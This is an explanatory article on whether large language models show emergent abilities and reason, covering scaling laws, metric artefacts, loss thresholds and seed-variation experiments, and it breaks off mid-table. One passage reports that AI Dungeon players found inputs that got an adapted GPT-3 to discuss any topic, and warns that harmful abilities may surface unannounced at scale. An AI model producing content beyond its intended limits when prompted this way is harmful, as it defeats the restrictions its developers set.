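# Reasoning and emergence in large language models: the dispute and the case for reliability

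## The claims in dispute and the terms needed to follow them

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. People use it to answer questions, write programs, translate and do much else. Researchers disagree about two claims about these models. The first is that models gain some abilities suddenly as they grow, so nobody could have predicted those abilities by studying smaller versions. The second is that the models reason, while sceptics think they only match patterns from the training text in elaborate ways. Many engineers who build products with the models think both disputes matter less than whether a system works every time.

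### Tokens, parameters and loss

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind much of the argument, a token averaged about 0.7 words, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it. Given some text, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. There is no agreed size at which a model counts as "large". Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, proposed a threshold of one billion tokens of training text, with no minimum network size.

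The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a program runs the model over the text, compares its predictions with the token that came next, and shifts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Nobody writes in rules of grammar or arithmetic, and the text needs no labels because, as *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) explains, the prediction task comes from the raw text itself.

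Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It is the average of −ln *p* over the tokens in a sample of text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. A model that was certain and right every time would have a loss of zero, and one that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the loss falls as the training run gets larger, whether one counts size in parameters, in training data or in computation. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that, with enough data and training, the loss *L* depended on the number of parameters *N* as follows:

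$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

The exponent is small, so the loss falls slowly and steadily, by a factor of about 0.95 with each doubling of *N*. For models of 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters, the formula gives losses of about 2.07, 1.95 and 1.60. These sizes lie beyond the range of the original fit, so the numbers only illustrate the trend. Going from the smallest model to the largest, a 29-fold increase, raises the typical probability assigned to the right token from about 13% to about 20%.

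Later versions of the law usually add a constant, *L*∞, for the floor that the loss approaches as the model grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such laws as local descriptions of measurements, not theorems, because the slope differs between experimental settings.

### The 2022 claim

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, but people usually want a model that can do particular tasks. The usual test in 2020 was few-shot prompting, in which the tester places a few solved examples before a new problem and the model continues the text, with no change to its parameters. The GPT-3 team tested arithmetic this way. They generated 2,000 random problems of each type and counted an answer as right only if it matched the correct one exactly.

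*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) shows that accuracy on three-digit addition was at most about 1% for models with up to 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. By the formula above, the loss falls by less than a quarter over the same range.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gathered dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* and called them emergent abilities. They defined an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger ...", and argued that nobody could therefore have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. As evidence, they plotted the score on a task against the computation used in training, with one point for each model. For an emergent ability, the scores stay near the level of random guessing, sometimes across several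 orders of magnitude of computation, and then rise sharply. They called this change a phase transition, borrowing the term for a dramatic change in a system's overall behaviour.

Some of their cases concerned knowledge and language rather than arithmetic. On a benchmark of questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did far better. They also cited a failed prediction about Word in Context, a test of the meanings of words in sentences. The largest GPT-3 model scored at chance on the one-example version of the test. GPT-3's developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested building a different kind of model. Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters but no such redesign, later scored above chance.

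"Emergent" here means that a score first rises above chance, which can still be far from mastery. Wei and colleagues listed three-digit addition as emerging at 13 billion parameters, a size at which GPT-3 still got 92% of sums wrong. They also said that the threshold for an ability is not fixed. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while two older models more than twice its size did not. Wei and colleagues suggested better training data and differences in design as likely reasons.

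Addition has since become easy for small models. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports 100% accuracy on simple addition for a version of Meta's LLaMA 3 with 8 billion parameters and no special training in arithmetic. The old thresholds therefore no longer apply, but it is still disputed whether abilities appear abruptly within a family of models and whether anyone can predict them. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that a score that gives no credit for partly right answers might hide steady improvement, though they thought this was at best an incomplete explanation.

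### Why unannounced abilities worried people

Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, had worked out the consequences for safety a few months earlier. They started from the odd fact that a large model's loss is predictable but its particular skills are not. They argued that both can be true for the same reason that seasonal averages are easier to forecast than tomorrow's weather. Any one task is a small part of what a model does, so performance on it can change quickly even while overall performance changes smoothly.

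The pairing matters because it affects developers' decisions. Predictable loss helps a company justify the cost of a larger model before training it, but the company cannot tell in advance which skills the model will have. Ganguli and colleagues raised the possibility that a harmful ability could be absent from every small model researchers examine but present in the large one released to the public. Their own examples of abrupt gains, in arithmetic, exam-style questions and short computer programs, were harmless.

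They also described another way an ability can surprise people, in which the model already has it but nobody has typed the input that would reveal it. The makers of the video game AI Dungeon had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic. An ability discovered this way looks sudden to the user even if it grew gradually with scale.

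### Three meanings of "emergent"

Much of the dispute is over what "emergent" means. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) collects definitions from the writer George Henry Lewes in 1877 to the present, and finds that the one from Wei and colleagues is the most used in academic work on language models. Under that definition, an ability is emergent if it appears suddenly as models get larger.

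A year earlier, Bommasani and colleagues had used the word differently, without requiring that the behaviour appear suddenly. They called behaviour emergent when it is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed", meaning that nobody set out to train it. Their example was GPT-3's ability to take on a new task from a description in the prompt, which its developers had neither trained for nor expected.

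An ability can be emergent in either of these senses without the other. The GPT-3 team invented word puzzles that were too artificial to be likely in the training text, such as recovering a word after someone has put a punctuation mark or space between all its letters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* shows scores on these puzzles rising mostly smoothly with model size. Wei and colleagues' list includes an example of the reverse, a method for eight-digit addition in which researchers explicitly train a model to write out its intermediate results. This training helped only in models of about 40 million parameters or more.

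Physicists and biologists use "emergence" in a third sense, to mean the formation of a new level of organisation. Water, for example, is wet, though a single water molecule is not. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, treats this novelty of the whole as the defining feature of emergence and notes that nobody has established whether discontinuity or unpredictability is necessary or sufficient for it. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, want to reserve the word for abilities that depend on a new and simpler organisation inside the network. Showing this requires evidence from the network's internal workings, which a plot of scores against size cannot provide. Someone who denies that abilities appear suddenly may therefore not disagree with someone who insists that they are emergent.

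### Two meanings of "reasoning"

"Reasoning" is similarly ambiguous. In one sense, a system reasons if its conclusions follow from what it was given. In a stricter sense, it must also reach them by valid steps. A pupil can copy a correct answer without working through the steps, or use a sound method and still get the wrong answer because of a mistake in the last subtraction.

GPT-3's 80% accuracy on three-digit addition is evidence about its conclusions. To learn about the process behind them, the GPT-3 team searched the training data for the test problems. They found only 17 of the 2,000 additions, so the model could not have memorised many of the answers directly. They also noticed that its mistakes often came from failing to carry a 1, which is an error in calculation rather than one you would expect from a lookup table. This suggests that the model was calculating, but the search covered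 only two ways of writing a sum, and the errors are not enough to identify the procedure the network was following.

A chain of thought is the working a model writes out before its answer, which gives researchers more than the answer to examine. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) checked by hand 50 chains that had led LaMDA, a Google model, to the right answer on school mathematics problems. The steps were valid in 48 of them, and in the other two the model had reached the answer by coincidence. Of 50 chains that ended in a wrong answer, 46% were almost correct, with only a minor mistake such as a miscalculation or a missing step. In this small sample, right answers usually followed valid steps, but not always, and wrong answers often followed steps that were almost correct.

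Even if every step in a written chain of thought is correct, the network may have computed the answer in a different way. Wei and colleagues therefore left open whether the network was "actually" reasoning.

### Where the two disputes meet

The same chain-of-thought experiments linked the question of reasoning to that of sudden abilities. In chain-of-thought prompting, the tester's solved examples include the working as well as the answers. In one problem from the paper, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included the working, it subtracted, added and reached the correct answer, 9.

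The benefit of chain-of-thought prompting appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than when they answered directly. The same pattern held for a task that required only joining the last letters of the words in a name. The examples showed the whole method, but small models still could not apply it to new names. Wei and colleagues included chain-of-thought prompting in their list of emergent abilities based on this evidence. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey from the end of 2022, drew the general conclusion in a heading that reasoning "seems an emergent ability" of these models.

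Reasoning thus became the leading example of emergence, and emergence in turn lent support to the claim that large models reason. If multi-step problem solving is absent from small models and appears at a threshold, that would suggest large models do something new beyond matching patterns better, but it would not prove it, because they might only have gained a richer stock of patterns. Large models might also reason even if the jump is a product of the scoring, since they could have acquired the ability gradually.

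The models have also changed since the argument began, when it concerned the effect of a few examples in a prompt. Berti and colleagues devote part of their survey to reasoning models. Developers train these models further by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, so that they routinely write long chains of thought. Researchers now also have to consider what this training adds.

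### The positions

The 2022 view of emergence, that scale brings abilities nobody can foresee, has met two objections. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the jumps come from the choice of score, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents this objection directly after the original claim. Others, including Krakauer and colleagues, think that a jump in a score would be the wrong evidence for emergence even if it were real. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, agrees that the debate over metrics misses the point but, unlike them, concludes that the abilities are genuinely emergent, because they come from the cooperation of many simple units and nobody can derive them from the behaviour of any one.

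Rogers and Luccioni make the sceptical case about reasoning. When a model fails on an altered version of a task it had seemed to master, they take this as a sign that it had relied on a narrow shortcut rather than the general principle. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by contrast, reports that models often fail on problems people also find hard, which is some evidence that their reasoning resembles human reasoning.

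Many developers take no part in these arguments. They need to know whether a system will give an acceptable result on every input, and how to arrange the surrounding work for the times when it does not. Rogers and Luccioni suggest that "robust", to an engineer, means something like "sufficiently useful in practice". The most famous result in the emergence debate, a rise from 1% to 80% on three-digit sums, astonished researchers but fails that standard. Accounting software that got one sum in five wrong would be worthless, so a sensible developer would use ordinary code for the addition.

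People who take the practical view still face some of the scientific questions. Rogers and Luccioni object that usefulness in practice is safe to assume only while the inputs resemble the training data. In many applications, perhaps most, that resemblance fades as new topics come up, usage shifts, and the right answers to factual questions change. How well the system then performs depends a good deal on whether the model has learned a general method or a shortcut that happened to fit the old inputs.

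## How scoring and prompting can make steady progress look sudden

A benchmark score depends on the model's answers and the rule used to mark them. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the marking rule could have produced the sudden gains of the 2022 papers. On their account, a model's chance of getting each token right grows steadily with size, and a strict rule hides the early part of that growth. Other researchers argued that large models had become good at picking up a task from solved examples in the prompt, and that this one skill looked like many new ones.

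### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

The argument starts from the scaling law. Suppose the loss per token on some task falls smoothly as the number of parameters *N* grows, where *a* and *c* are positive constants:

$$\text{loss}(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{-a}$$

The loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the right token. Turning this around gives

$$p(N) = e^{-\text{loss}(N)}$$

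so *p* rises smoothly towards 1 as the loss falls towards zero. Now suppose the right answer is *L* tokens long and the tester uses exact match, which gives no credit unless every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

$$\text{exact match} \approx p^L = e^{-L \times \text{loss}(N)}$$

A tester could also count the wrong tokens. The expected number is *L*(1 − *p*), which falls linearly as *p* rises. The two measures compare as follows for a ten-token answer.

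| Chance *p* of a right token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Anyone who looked only at exact match would conclude that the first model cannot do the task, although it already gets half the tokens right. Going from the first row to the second removes three errors per answer but adds only 11 points to the score. The next step removes half as many errors but adds 49 points.

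The distortion grows with the length of the answer. At *p* = 0.8, exact match is 80% for a one-token answer, 33% for five tokens and 11% for ten. The exponential form of the formula implies that exact match stays low until the loss has fallen to about 1/*L*, so longer answers seem to need larger models.

If every answer in three-digit addition had three equally difficult digits, GPT-3's scores of about 1%, 8% and 80% would, by the same formula, correspond to getting about 22%, 43% and 93% of the digits right. These figures are rough, because some sums have four digits and a missed carry can make more than one digit wrong. Still, they make the jump look much less mysterious, since the model that scored 8% may already have been getting more than four digits in ten right.

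The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false but keep because the resulting curves resemble the published ones. If a model's errors tend to cluster in the same answers, exact match will be higher than *p^L* and the distortion smaller. The second assumption, that loss on the task falls smoothly, matters more, because scaling laws describe only the average loss over all text.

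Multiple-choice questions need a separate explanation because the model makes only one choice, so errors cannot multiply across a string of tokens. Wei and colleagues cited such tasks in 2022 to argue that a lack of partial credit could not fully explain the sudden jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the usual multiple-choice score is also harsh. It is 1 if the model gives the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. With two options, raising the probability of the right one from 49% to 51% changes this score from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right answer, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

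This applies directly to a single question. A benchmark score averages many questions, so it jumps only if the model crosses the halfway line on a large share of them at about the same size. That can happen when the questions are similar in difficulty, but the scoring rule alone does not guarantee it.

### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues began by rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic. They used the four sizes of the model that OpenAI offered to the public at the time, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Each model multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. The researchers then scored the same outputs in two ways. Under exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits stayed near zero and then rose sharply as the models got larger. Under token edit distance,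 which counts the tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the right answer, the models improved gradually with size. As answers got longer, accuracy fell roughly geometrically and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length, about as the formulas predict.

Four models are not many for judging whether a curve is smooth, especially when the largest is 26 times the size of the next. Berti and colleagues add that the rescored curves still have irregularities, and that Schaeffer and colleagues gave no error bounds or statistical test for the match with their formula. They also doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic ability at all. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. This is a good reason not to use edit distance to decide whether a model can add, but it is a weaker objection to how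 Schaeffer and colleagues used it, which was to check whether the small models' outputs were getting any closer to the right ones.

The next test covered BIG-bench, a set of 204 tasks that 450 researchers compiled, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*. If the jumps came from the scoring rather than from changes in the models, they should cluster under a few harsh metrics instead of showing up under any reasonable one. Schaeffer and colleagues found possible jumps under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. They also checked a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, had annotated by hand, and found that exact match and the multiple-choice score accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

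That percentage is weaker evidence than it looks, because the most widely used metrics would account for most of the jumps anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BIG-bench often scores one task by several metrics, and that the other metrics did not show the jump. They checked this directly for LaMDA, because BIG-bench had published its outputs. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice score jumped, the jump disappeared when they used the Brier score instead. But Berti and colleagues count only three such tasks, and think one of them never showed a real jump.

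The count of 5 metrics out of 39 depends on a numerical definition of a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues took the difference between the best and worst scores across model sizes and divided it by the typical step from one size to the next. According to Berti and colleagues, the study counted a result as emergent only if this ratio was above 100, which they consider too strict. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get a ratio of just 8.5, though most people would call the last step a jump. A lower cut-off might have added metrics to the list. The count could also be too high, because BIG-bench combines more than 200 tasks with dozens of metrics and about ten model families, and a few of that many curves will look abrupt by chance.

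For their last test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create jumps on purpose in image models, for which they knew of no reports of sudden abilities. In one experiment, small networks compressed photographs and then reconstructed them, and the average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. The researchers then scored the networks by the share of images with an error below a fixed cut-off, and under some cut-offs the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. In two other experiments, networks classified handwritten characters and digits. Accuracy on single images rose unremarkably, but when a network got credit only for classifying every image in a group correctly, the curve resembled the published jumps in language models.

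These experiments prove that a scoring rule can produce such a curve with no sudden change in the network. We cannot learn from them how often that happened in the language-model results, because that requires examining those models' outputs.

### Success rates too low to measure

A small test set can make a weak ability look like no ability, even if the tester accepts exact match as the metric. A test of 100 questions can only give scores in steps of one percentage point. The first model in the table above gets about one answer in a thousand exactly right, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions. The tester would need about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one right answer.

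Schaeffer and colleagues therefore generated more arithmetic problems and measured GPT-3's exact-match accuracy again. All four models, including the smallest, now scored above chance. Accuracy improved steadily with size on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% looks as large as one from 10% to 100%. Berti and colleagues object that such a scale makes any curve look smoother. On some of these tasks, accuracy still went from under 10% to nearly 100% between the two largest models, which they regard as a significant jump. Both descriptions are accurate, since the small models had some ability but too little to be useful.

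A shortage of test questions matters more in some cases than in others. One of the BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues analysed, on logical arguments, had only 32 questions, so one lucky guess moved the score by about three percentage points. GPT-3's developers used 2,000 arithmetic problems of each type, enough to detect a success rate well below 1%, so a shortage of questions cannot explain the jump in three-digit addition.

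### Wei's replies

Jason Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, accepted that some tasks improve smoothly under a softer metric, but he still thought the jumps mattered because people want an exactly right answer for many tasks. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591 but still useless, and any partial credit for it would be arbitrary. He added that researchers tend to improve whatever their benchmarks measure, so benchmarks should measure what matters.

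Wei's second point was that a smooth measure would be very valuable if researchers could use it on small models to predict when a larger model's exact score would rise sharply. He had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly objected in Quanta Magazine that the Stanford paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when, so the abilities remain unpredictable in that sense.

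He also denied that the jumps always disappear. For the 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues had plotted the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-bench tasks where LaMDA's scores rose suddenly. In all six, the loss was already improving in small models whose scores were no better than chance, which fits the account Schaeffer and colleagues later published. But in the three tasks where the model had to write out an answer, the loss curve also bent at the model size where the score rose suddenly. The bend was clearest in a task on transliterating from the International Phonetic Alphabet, where Wei saw a large kink that would have been hard to predict.

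The results on the three multiple-choice tasks are harder to explain as steady progress. Larger models gave both right and wrong answers a higher average log-probability. Wei and colleagues explained that larger models give fewer extreme probabilities, which raises both averages. Loss on the right answer can therefore fall because a model guesses more cautiously, even if it gets no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The two averages diverged only at the model size where accuracy rose. One of the three tasks had only 32 questions, so this evidence is suggestive rather than strong.

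A different set of plots in the 2022 paper is now less convincing. Wei and colleagues rescored three tasks with metrics that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE, which compare the words in an output with those in a reference text, and the jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues later simulated BLEU and a version of ROUGE, and found that both fall sharply when the error rate per token rises only slightly. BLEU, for example, is usually zero if the output shares no run of four words with the reference. These metrics can therefore distort progress in much the same way as exact match, even though they give partial credit.

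Wei also answered critics who said that the jumps come from plotting model size on a logarithmic axis. He replotted the arithmetic results on a linear axis and still found a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Others had said that the curves would be smooth if there were more models between the sizes tested. Wei thought this reasonable, since one extra parameter is very unlikely to take a model from guessing to 90%. But a continuous curve can stay flat for a long way before it rises, and nobody can predict the rise by extending the flat part.

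Wei's last examples were tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes before it improves. He doubted that any change of metric would make such a curve look predictable, but separating the easy questions from the hard ones might. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that a benchmark often mixes the two. If models get worse on the easy questions while they improve on the hard ones, the overall score can stagnate and then climb suddenly, even though each group has an understandable curve.

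Wei also suggested that chain-of-thought prompting hurts small models because writing out long chains of reasoning confuses them. This is close to the mechanism his critics had proposed, in which errors compound over the steps of any long task. If a model often makes mistakes, writing out ten steps hurts it more than it helps.

### What remains of the 2022 claim

Schaeffer and colleagues have the stronger argument on the first half of the 2022 definition, that small models lack the ability, at least in arithmetic. The small GPT-3 models they tested scored above chance once the test was large enough, and outputs got closer to the right answers as model size increased. So a score of zero on a strict test is poor evidence that a model has learned nothing.

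Wei was right about how well jumps could be predicted in 2023. The formula *p^L* explains a jump after it has happened, but to forecast one, a developer would have to measure *p* on the task in small models and extrapolate it correctly to a large one. Schaeffer and colleagues did not do that.

The disagreement about abruptness is partly about what changes abruptly. Exact-match scores do rise suddenly, and so does a model's usefulness to someone who needs right answers. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that these jumps can occur without a sudden change in what the model has learned. Such changes may still happen sometimes, and some researchers have since found that training runs split into successes and failures even when they measured a continuous loss.

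The paper claims only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and it says explicitly that it does not rule out real ones in language models. The publicity went further. In *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Schaeffer said that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. On artificial general intelligence, he said that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming".

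A harmful ability can still surprise developers even if every underlying quantity changes smoothly. Suppose a harmful task takes ten correct tokens or steps in a row. A developer who tests small models for complete success will find almost none, and may then train a larger model that succeeds most of the time. Ganguli and colleagues worried about this situation in 2022. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest better ways to test, by measuring partial progress and using enough questions to detect rare successes.

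### Abilities that depend on the prompt

Most of the original examples of emergence came from few-shot prompts. A few-shot test measures both whether the model can do the task and whether it can work out from the solved examples what the task is. Researchers call the second skill in-context learning.

Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two. Berti and colleagues report that Lu's team ran models from four families, GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon, on 22 tasks. Without solved examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than guessing and showed no emergent abilities, except on two tasks. One tested knowledge of Hinduism, which a model can pass from memory. The other tested grammar using nonsense words, which requires a feel for linguistic form but little reasoning. Havlík quotes the team's conclusion that the supposed emergent abilities "result from a combination of in-context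 learning, model memory, and linguistic knowledge".

People often ask chatbots questions without giving examples and get good answers. Developers make this possible partly through instruction tuning, in which they train a model further on many tasks phrased as instructions. This training might give the model new abilities or only make its existing ones easier to use.

Three of Lu's team, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, took up this question in a follow-up, *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025). They instruction-tuned LLaMA-2 and Mistral models of 7 or 13 billion parameters to produce 90 tuned models, then compared these with the untuned originals. The tuned models got only an instruction, while the untuned ones got solved examples. Tuned and untuned models tended to do well and badly on the same tasks. The tests also included six BIG-bench tasks, three from the list of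 emergent abilities and three not on it. On these six, none of the tuned models solved a task that the untuned ones could not solve with examples.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues then made the prompts harder to see whether tuned and untuned models would perform differently. Both did poorly on prompts translated into Scottish Gaelic, and both got worse when the researchers changed the labels in a reasoning task from "Premise" and "Hypothesis" to "Input 1" and "Input 2". Familiar labels would help a model that draws on similar passages in its training text, but a model with an abstract grasp of the task should not need them. The researchers concluded that both kinds of model extrapolate from their pretraining data, but they do not say that the models merely recall it.

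The correlation is not strong enough evidence for this conclusion. Two pupils may find the same exam questions hard and still use different methods, and a task with confusing wording will be hard for almost any model. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also could not rule out that some of the test questions were in the pretraining data for LLaMA-2 and Mistral, which would help both versions of a model on the same tasks.

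If Lu and colleagues are right, the many abilities that appear with scale would reduce to one very general ability, in-context learning, which their account does not explain. Bigoulaeva and colleagues write that an untuned model can generalise from examples in a prompt only if it is large enough, and that how it does so is an open question.

The two sides also mean partly different things by "ability". Wei and colleagues explicitly counted a model as having an ability if it succeeded with a few-shot prompt. Lu and colleagues ask whether the model can do the task without that help, which is a stricter and perhaps sometimes unfair test. An untuned model has learned to continue text, so if it fails on a question given without examples, it may be unable to solve the problem, or it may not have treated the text as a question to answer.

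Berti and colleagues doubt that the findings carry over to newer systems. They point to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 96.4% on a test of school mathematics, and to OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which scored 87.7% on doctoral-level science questions. A model might reach such scores by extrapolating from better data, so high scores alone do not refute the account. But Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude from their results that language models in general extend existing patterns and do not make truly novel inferences. The largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters, and none of their models had gone through the reinforcement learning that developers now use to train reasoning models.

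## Sudden changes that remain under smooth measures

Exact match and small test sets explain many of the jumps reported in 2022, but not all. On some tasks, models make no progress for a long time and then improve, even under measures that should register partial progress. The evidence comes from comparing models by pretraining loss instead of size, from training the same small model hundreds of times, and from looking inside networks while they learn.

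### A threshold in the loss

Size is a poor guide to how much a model has learned. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a benchmark of questions in 57 subjects, because Meta trained it on more text and filtered the text better. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) therefore compared models by their pretraining loss in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy, or checkpoint, of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 benchmarks.

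On a plot of score against loss, the points for all three models fell on the same curve. A small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly got about the same score if their losses were equal. On eight benchmarks, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese test called C-Eval, and a set of math word problems in English and Chinese versions. On these, all three models stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then gradually improved.

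Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with smooth measures. The probability the models gave to the right option also stayed flat until the loss reached about 2.2. The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear, did improve earlier, but a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. If each of four options is right equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on option A gets an average Brier score of 1.5, summing the squared errors over the options. A model that always gives each option 25% also ignores the question, but gets a better score of 0.75. Only a score below 0.75 requires some knowledge, and the models reached that only after passing the loss threshold.

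These results led Du and colleagues to redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent from models with higher pretraining loss and present in models with lower loss. This gives a threshold in size as well. With a fixed amount of training text, the loss follows

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where *L*∞ is again the floor, and *N*₀ and α are fitted constants. If the ability appears when the loss falls to η, the model must be large enough that

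$$\left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha} \le \eta - L_\infty$$

Solving for *N* gives

$$N \ge N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

If α = 0.34 and the threshold lies 0.5 above the floor, the model needs 0.5^(−1/0.34) × *N*₀, or about 7.7 *N*₀ parameters. If the threshold is only 0.4 above the floor, it needs about 14.8 *N*₀. An error of 0.1 in estimating the threshold almost doubles the predicted size, so a model family can pass a threshold that its developers thought was far away.

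The curves bend at the threshold but do not jump. Models with a loss just below 2.2 do only slightly better than guessing, so the finding supports the unpredictability part of the 2022 claim more than the abruptness part.

The evidence for the location of the bend is also limited, because only three training runs passed it. Du and colleagues trained 28 further models of up to 6 billion parameters, on at most 500 billion tokens, and none did much better than guessing on the four hard benchmarks. They scored the word problems only by exact match, so the two thresholds for those problems are still open to Schaeffer's objection. The loss also depends on the training text and on how a developer divides it into tokens, so 2.2 is not a universal constant.

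### How small jumps can add up to a smooth curve

If some abilities have thresholds, why does the pretraining loss fall so smoothly? Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a network learns many separate skills or facts, which they called quanta, and that it either has a given one or does not. It learns the most frequently useful ones first. Suppose a model needs the *k*-th most common skill on a share of tokens proportional to *k*^−(α+1), and each new skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens that need it. After learning *n* skills, the model still pays for all the ones it lacks:

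$$L_n - L_\infty \;\propto\; \sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \;\approx\; \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to *N*, and the loss above the floor is proportional to *N*^−α, which is a scaling law. The individual jumps are too small to see. A skill that matters for one token in 100,000 might cut the loss on that token from 5 to 0, but the average loss would fall by only 0.00005.

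Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with this structure. It had 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. For each subtask, a small network had to compute whether the number of 1s among three particular bits was odd. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the average loss over all 500 followed a power law.

The results on real text were less tidy. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on individual tokens across the sizes of Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, but on most it improved at several sizes. Their explanation is that most tokens depend on many skills at once. This may be right, but the curve would also be gradual if the network learned gradually, and they admit that this is perhaps the simpler explanation.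 According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory predicts well how the loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls during training. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still uses the theory, deriving a scaling law from it for developers who are running out of new text.

Michaud and colleagues had only one training run for each model size, so a sharp drop on some token might have been an accident of that run. They suggested training each size with several random seeds to check this.

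### The same model trained hundreds of times

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) did this with many small networks in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. To make the task learnable, they had the models write the answer backwards, with extra marks showing which digits belonged together. For each network size, they trained 200 models that differed only in the random seed.

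At many sizes, the runs split into a group with high accuracy on the longer sums and a group that mostly failed. As the networks got larger, the share of successful runs and their average score both rose gradually, except that highly successful runs appeared abruptly at certain sizes. This happened at three layers when Zhao and colleagues varied the number of layers, and at two attention heads per layer when they varied the width of a six-layer network. They take these sizes to be the minimum capacity for the task.

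The most common result jumped only at a size above this minimum. The table uses invented numbers to show how that can happen. In it, successful runs always score 90% and failed ones 10%.

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Typical (median) run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 14% | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 30% | 10% |
| 3 | 45% | 46% | 10% |
| 4 | 65% | 62% | 90% |
| 5 | 85% | 78% | 90% |

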